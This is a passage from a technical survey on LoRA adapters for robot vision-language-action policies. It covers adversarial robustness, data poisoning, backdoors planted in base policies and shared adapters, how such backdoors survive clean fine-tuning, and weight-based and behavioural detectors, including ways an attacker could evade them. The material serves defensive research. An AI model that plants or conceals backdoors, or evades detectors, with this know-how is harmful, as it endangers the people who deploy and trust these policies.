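The cosine of the two updates is zero whenever the columns of B₁ are perpendicular to those of B₂, even if A₁ and A₂ are identical. When A₁ and A₂ are identical, both adapters respond to the same inputs, and each changes the output in a way the other's training did not account for. The second adapter leaves the first undisturbed only if A₂x is close to zero on the inputs that matter to the first. Two defences for one robot camera process nearly the same images, so this is unlikely unless training enforces it.

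Sequential training handles the problem by letting each new adapter adjust to the earlier ones, but the later adapters then depend on them. Removing the second of five would leave the last three correcting for a change that is no longer there. Laboratories also could not train their adapters independently and combine them afterwards. Elytra's experiments add adapters in sequence but do not test removing one.

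### Rank and storage

A sum of n adapters of rank r can have rank up to nr. A developer can store it exactly by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices:

$$B_1A_1+B_2A_2=\begin{bmatrix}B_1&B_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{bmatrix}$$

In a layer of width 768, each rank-16 adapter has 24,576 values. Five adapters have a combined rank of up to 80 and take up 21% as much space as the full matrix, and 24 take up as much as the matrix itself. Merging their sum into the frozen weights removes the runtime overhead, but the developer must keep the separate factors to be able to remove one adapter later.

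Rank growth is partly an advantage, because a sum of adapters can suppress a larger number of sensitive directions than any one of them. Compressing the sum back to the original rank loses this advantage. If two rank-16 updates are equally strong in all their directions and share none of them, the best rank-16 approximation of their sum has an error of 71% of the sum's Frobenius norm. Masks like those in *MergeVLA* also increase storage, because switching off individual entries of a low-rank matrix usually makes it full-rank. The developer must then store either the full matrix or the factors plus a mask for each task.

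The rescaling rule of Zhang and colleagues would work unchanged on low-rank updates, since multiplying by 1.35 does not affect the rank. An average of two rank-32 encoder updates would have rank up to 64, and in a layer of width 1,024 it would need an eighth of the full matrix's storage. But the method needs source updates that already protect their own policies, and none of the patch defences has a tested LoRA version.

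### Protection against other attacks

A transferred update protects against roughly the same attacks as the defence it came from. When Zhang and colleagues moved EDPA-trained updates between OpenVLA policies, the target policy succeeded in 59.2% of attempts on Goal under EDPA patches, but in only 2.0% under the attention-based AGSD patches. With SARF-trained updates, it succeeded in 72.4% under EDPA patches and 71.8% under AGSD patches. Rescaling improved both kinds of update, but did not make either protect against an attack that the source defence could not resist.

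Elytra's adapters differ in the same way. The square-patch adapter also protected against circular patches, but it raised accuracy under PGD by less than a point. The PGD adapter transferred better, with large gains under FGSM and AutoAttack and smaller ones under both patches. The AutoAttack gain is not surprising, since AutoAttack includes two variants of PGD.

Combining updates for different attacks can make a model robust to more of them, but joint training may still do better. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of one robust CIFAR-10 classifier against three attacks. The first limits the largest change to any pixel value, the second the sum of the absolute changes, and the third the square root of the sum of their squares. The best weighted average of the copies resisted all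 three attacks on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three at once. A developer who wants a different balance between the attacks can change the weights in the average without further training. But the short fine-tuning that produced the copies did not work well from an ordinary classifier, so this approach also depends on starting with a robust model.

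## Poisoned training data, backdoors and untrusted adapters

Sharing updates saves computation, but a developer who uses another laboratory's update, a downloaded base policy or demonstrations recorded by other people has to trust whoever produced them. An attacker who controls any of these can attack the fine-tuning process without touching the robot's camera or surroundings. Untargeted poisoning adds wrong examples to make the model worse at its task in general, whereas a backdoor does no visible harm until its trigger appears.

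### Low rank and poisoned examples

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under both kinds of poisoning. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the gradients that two training examples produce:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta F(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta F(x')$$

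F is the network's output and θ the trained weights. A training step on one example strongly changes the output for the other if K is large, and does not change it if K is zero. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network, in which the kernel K stays constant during training.

Let z and z′ be the inputs that one layer receives for the two examples. Under full fine-tuning, the layer's own weights contribute zᵀz′ to the kernel. Under LoRA, with B at zero and A random, they contribute zᵀAᵀAz′. The difference is

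$$z^{\top}\big(A^{\top}A-I\big)\,z'$$

For a layer with n inputs and a rank r far below n, AᵀA has r nonzero eigenvalues of about nσ², where σ² is the variance of the random entries in A. Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n), so these eigenvalues are about 1/3 and the other n − r are zero. AᵀA − I then has no positive eigenvalue, so an example's kernel with itself is never larger under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues derive from this that LoRA has lower Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the training data can change the model.

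They then argue that an update with few directions tends to weaken backdoors but make wrong labels more harmful. A backdoor works best when clean and triggered examples change the weights independently, because the model can then learn the hidden behaviour without losing the ordinary one. Having few directions leaves less room for that. Wrong labels do the most damage when their gradients overlap with those of correct examples, which is more likely when there are few directions.

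If a layer's inputs for two examples are perpendicular, full fine-tuning on one doesn't affect the other through that layer's weights. LoRA first multiplies the inputs by a matrix A. If A is random with r rows, the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors is typically about 1/√r in size, or 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512. At rank 8, a wrong label on one example therefore affects unrelated examples too.

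The proof covers only the size of the kernel. By the paper's measure, a smaller kernel should make LoRA more robust to every kind of poisoning. The exception for wrong labels comes from the separate argument about overlapping gradients. A smaller kernel also slows learning from clean examples. Trainers usually compensate with a higher learning rate, which strengthens the effect of the poisoned examples too.

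The main experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, on six binary text classification tasks, with LoRA at rank 8 and five repeats of each run. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen training examples reduced accuracy more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The gap was small on film reviews and larger on two tasks that compare pairs of sentences, and it grew with the share of flipped labels.

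LoRA did better against backdoors. On inputs with the trigger, it was up to 30% more accurate than full fine-tuning, and about equally accurate on one task. Accuracy without the trigger stayed normal under both methods. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for four other types of backdoor, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Type of backdoor | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers combined | 82.9 ± 6.8 | 89.1 ± 1.9 |
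| Poisoned examples with correct labels | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.3 |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4 ± 0.1 | 53.1 ± 2.4 |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.3 ± 0.9 | 85.5 ± 1.8 |

With the trigger in the instruction, both methods were close to guessing, so LoRA gave no useful protection. It also helped little in LLaMA-3.2-3B, a more recent model that generates text. With 2% of the training data poisoned, three backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests worked 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. The published rates are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that there were 99 test requests and that the differences amount to two to six requests.

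Liang and colleagues also varied LoRA's rank from 4 to 512. Higher ranks withstood flipped labels better, and accuracy on film reviews dropped markedly at ranks below 16. But resistance to backdoors declined as the rank rose. They trained low-rank LoRA at ten times the learning rate they used for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the comparison mixes the effects of rank and learning rate.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) supports the result for backdoors. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to recognise prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI system. After he added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, the backdoor worked on 52.8% of triggered inputs at rank 8 and on all of them at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 95% to 97% at every rank. A low rank therefore gave only partial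 protection, which was gone by rank 16.

The variance of the random starting values in A also matters, because a larger variance brings LoRA's kernel closer to that of full fine-tuning. The theory therefore predicts that a smaller variance gives more resistance to backdoors and less to wrong labels. In the experiments, a smaller variance helped against backdoors but hardly affected accuracy on clean data or after label flipping. In a test with 0.15% of the data poisoned, raising the variance sixfold lowered mean accuracy from 91.3% to 88.5% and increased the standard deviation from 1.3 to 6.4 points. Those runs used Xavier initialisation for A. With ordinary Gaussian initialisation, accuracy fell by only half a point. Liang and colleagues suggest that the theory does not fully explain these results because A changes during training, while their kernel depends only on its starting values.

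They advise using the lowest rank that still performs well. This would probably give robot policies little protection, since π0 needed rank 128 to match full fine-tuning on a new arm in tests by Kim and colleagues. None of these poisoning experiments involves a robot. The robot equivalent of a flipped label would be a faulty demonstration, and the results suggest, but do not show, that a carelessly collected dataset would harm a low-rank update more than full fine-tuning.

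### Backdoors already in the base policy

Any resistance LoRA has applies to backdoors in the user's training data, but the base policy may already contain a backdoor when the user downloads it. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who alters a policy before publishing it and has no access to the user's data or training. Their attack, INFUSE, makes the policy fail when an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, is in view. They then fine-tuned the altered policies on clean demonstrations, as a user would.

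The table gives success rates in per cent after this clean fine-tuning, averaged over four task suites or tasks in simulation and three tasks on the real arm. The last column is for BadVLA, the earlier backdoor attack on VLA policies.

| Policy and test | Clean base, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | BadVLA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4 | 95.0 | 3.1 | 62.2 |
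| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8 | 90.7 | 8.2 | 48.6 |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 21.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3 | 28.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 |

Policies with a clean base did about as well with the trigger object as without it, so the object itself did not confuse them. The evidence from the real arm is weaker because even the clean policy succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts. On π0.5, the backdoor lowered ordinary success by about 6 points, but a user without a clean version for comparison would have no reason to suspect an attack.

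Clean fine-tuning weakened BadVLA much more than INFUSE, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to where each backdoor sits in the model. In OpenVLA-OFT, clean fine-tuning changed the weights of the visual encoder, projector and language backbone 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the small modules that output actions and process the arm's joint readings. A backdoor confined to the parts that changed least kept an attack score of 95.3%. The score fell to 42.2% when the backdoor was spread over the whole model, and to 10.8% when it was in the parts that changed most.

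The score combines how much the policy's success rate drops when the trigger is present with how well the policy keeps its usual success rate without the trigger. It counts any failure, so these results show that the trigger makes the robot fail, but they don't show that it makes the robot carry out a particular harmful movement.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a backdoor that redirects the arm's path by poisoning 1% of the training data for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Spatial suite, then continuing training on clean data alone. The backdoor succeeded in 86.4% of 500 attempts before the clean training, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success without the trigger fell from 95.2% to 90.2% over the same 5,000 steps, so part of the drop in the backdoor's success rate probably reflects a general loss of skill.

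Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) report in *ATAAT* that their backdoors in VLA policies reached their target more than 80% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned. They expect the backdoors to survive clean fine-tuning because they sit in weights that later training barely updates, but this is an argument about gradients, not a measurement of persistence.

### What this means for a LoRA user

Zhou and colleagues do not state in the main text whether their simulated users trained every weight or only adapters. The consequences for someone who trains only LoRA are therefore an inference, but one layer is enough to show the reasoning. Suppose the trigger produces an input direction t in that layer, perpendicular to everything the clean demonstrations produce. The gradient of the full weight matrix is a sum of terms gxᵀ, one for each clean input x, so multiplying it by t gives zero. Full fine-tuning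 by plain gradient descent would leave the layer's response to t exactly as the attacker left it. With LoRA, the response after training is

$$\Big(W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)t=W_0t+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA_0t$$

where A₀ holds the random starting values of A. The planted response W₀t is still there. The second term is a side effect of the random start, and nothing in the clean data directs it against the backdoor.

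A component without adapters does not have even this side effect, so a user who freezes the visual encoder and adapts only the action expert keeps the encoder exactly as downloaded, including anything hidden in it. The measured results are consistent with this, since the backdoor survived best in the weights that changed least, and LoRA does not change the original weights at all.

Real triggers share features with ordinary objects, so clean training can also disturb a backdoor accidentally. A LoRA update that adds a strong new direction to the weights might do this more than small changes spread over all the weights. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one backdoored policy on clean data, using full fine-tuning for one, LoRA throughout the model for another and LoRA only in the action expert for a third, then compare their success rates with the trigger present.

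Simple defences did little against INFUSE. The attack score stayed above 87% whether Zhou and colleagues compressed the images heavily, added noise to them, or reset up to 20% of the policy's modules.

### Shared adapters and detectors

An untrusted adapter is easier to contain than an untrusted base policy, because the user can examine it separately and discard it. But adapters spread more widely. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face had more than 10,000 of them by January 2024 (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024, *PEFTGuard*) and now hosts hundreds of thousands (Lelle). Users often merge them into a model after only a brief check, which cannot reveal a backdoor if it uses only ordinary inputs.

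Larger models may be more vulnerable to such adapters. In Lelle's experiments, five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but produced a backdoor with a 58% success rate in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters and trained a neural network to classify adapters as clean or backdoored from their weights, without running the model. Average accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100% across seven language models and was at least 98% across five variants of LoRA. An earlier detector scored 88% on adapters for sentiment classification but 51%, no better than guessing, on adapters for following instructions. They also report that their detector worked on attack types and ranks missing from its training data and withstood five attempts to evade it, including added noise.

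Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a much simpler classifier. It takes five statistics from the update to each of four attention matrices in one layer. One of them is the share of the largest singular value in their sum:

$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

E is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. An update with singular values 3, 2 and 1 has an E of 0.5, and one with values 5, 0.5 and 0.5 has an E of 0.83. A backdoor often links a simple trigger to a fixed response, and the researchers expect this to concentrate the update in a few strong directions. For each of three language models, they calibrated the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It then labeled all 100 new adapters correctly.

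These scores are less reassuring for a large platform. Across the three models, the classifier raised no false alarms on 150 clean adapters, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, screening 100,000 clean adapters would flag 2,000 of them. The test adapters were also made with the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the calibration set. The researchers assume the attacker does not know about the detector, and warn that an attacker who does could spread the malicious change over more directions.

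Detectors based on weights may also fail on another model. Lelle found a single statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion version, its AUC (the probability that a backdoored adapter scores higher than a clean one) was only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. At that size, the random seed used in training changed the weights more than the poisoning did. A detection threshold set for rank 16 also missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

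Lelle's other detector runs the adapter with many short phrases placed before ordinary inputs and looks for phrases that change its answers. It transferred to the larger model without recalibration. Its AUC was 1.000 when the phrases resembled the real trigger and about 0.92 when they did not. In the latter case, it caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters with no false alarms. Using this approach on a robot policy would mean testing many objects in the camera view, and each test would be an attempt at a whole task instead of one line of text.

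None of the three studies tests a VLA policy, although Sun and colleagues include vision and multimodal models. The detectors examine adapters, so they don't help when the backdoor is in the base weights. Merging an adapter creates a similar problem because the merged policy has no separate part to remove, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* gives this as one reason backdoors persist. A user with a trusted copy of the original policy can subtract its weights from the merged policy's and examine the difference, but that difference may also contain everything the policy learned about its task.

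### Limits of security fine-tuning with adapters

Security fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a hidden behaviour, because the developer does not know the trigger, so the training examples do not contain it. Lelle cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which hidden behaviours in language models survived standard safety training. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies the same problem for LoRA and, according to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, links a backdoor's persistence and removal to the strength and alignment of the low-rank update. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

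A developer who has clean original weights has a better chance of removing a backdoor. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of removing one from a LoRA-tuned Llama-2-7B, using 2,500 clean examples per class. The best was fine-mixing, which interpolates between the backdoored and original weights and then trains briefly on clean data. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2% and kept accuracy at 96.1%. RETAIN does something similar for robot policies. Fine-mixing works only if the original weights are clean. If the downloaded base policy already contains the backdoor, as with INFUSE, interpolating towards it would restore the backdoor.

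A defensive adapter can protect a policy's owner against outsiders, such as someone who leaves a printed patch on the table, but it cannot stop the owner from removing the defence. Anyone who holds the files can delete the adapter and run the policy without it. Merging the adapter into the base policy first does not prevent this if the base is public, because the owner can download the original again. The policy does its ordinary tasks about as well without the defence. If the developer releases only the merged weights of a private model, removal is harder because the owner has no original to return to, but further fine-tuning on clean data may still erode the defence.

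Training against attacks also protects only against similar attacks. A patch with a different objective defeated the EDPA-trained policies. Such training does not cover poisoned data or altered base weights, so users have to rely on checking where a policy came from. Lelle assumes that users can compare a base model's hash, a short code computed from the whole file, with the published one. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since its release, but it does not rule out a backdoor planted before then.
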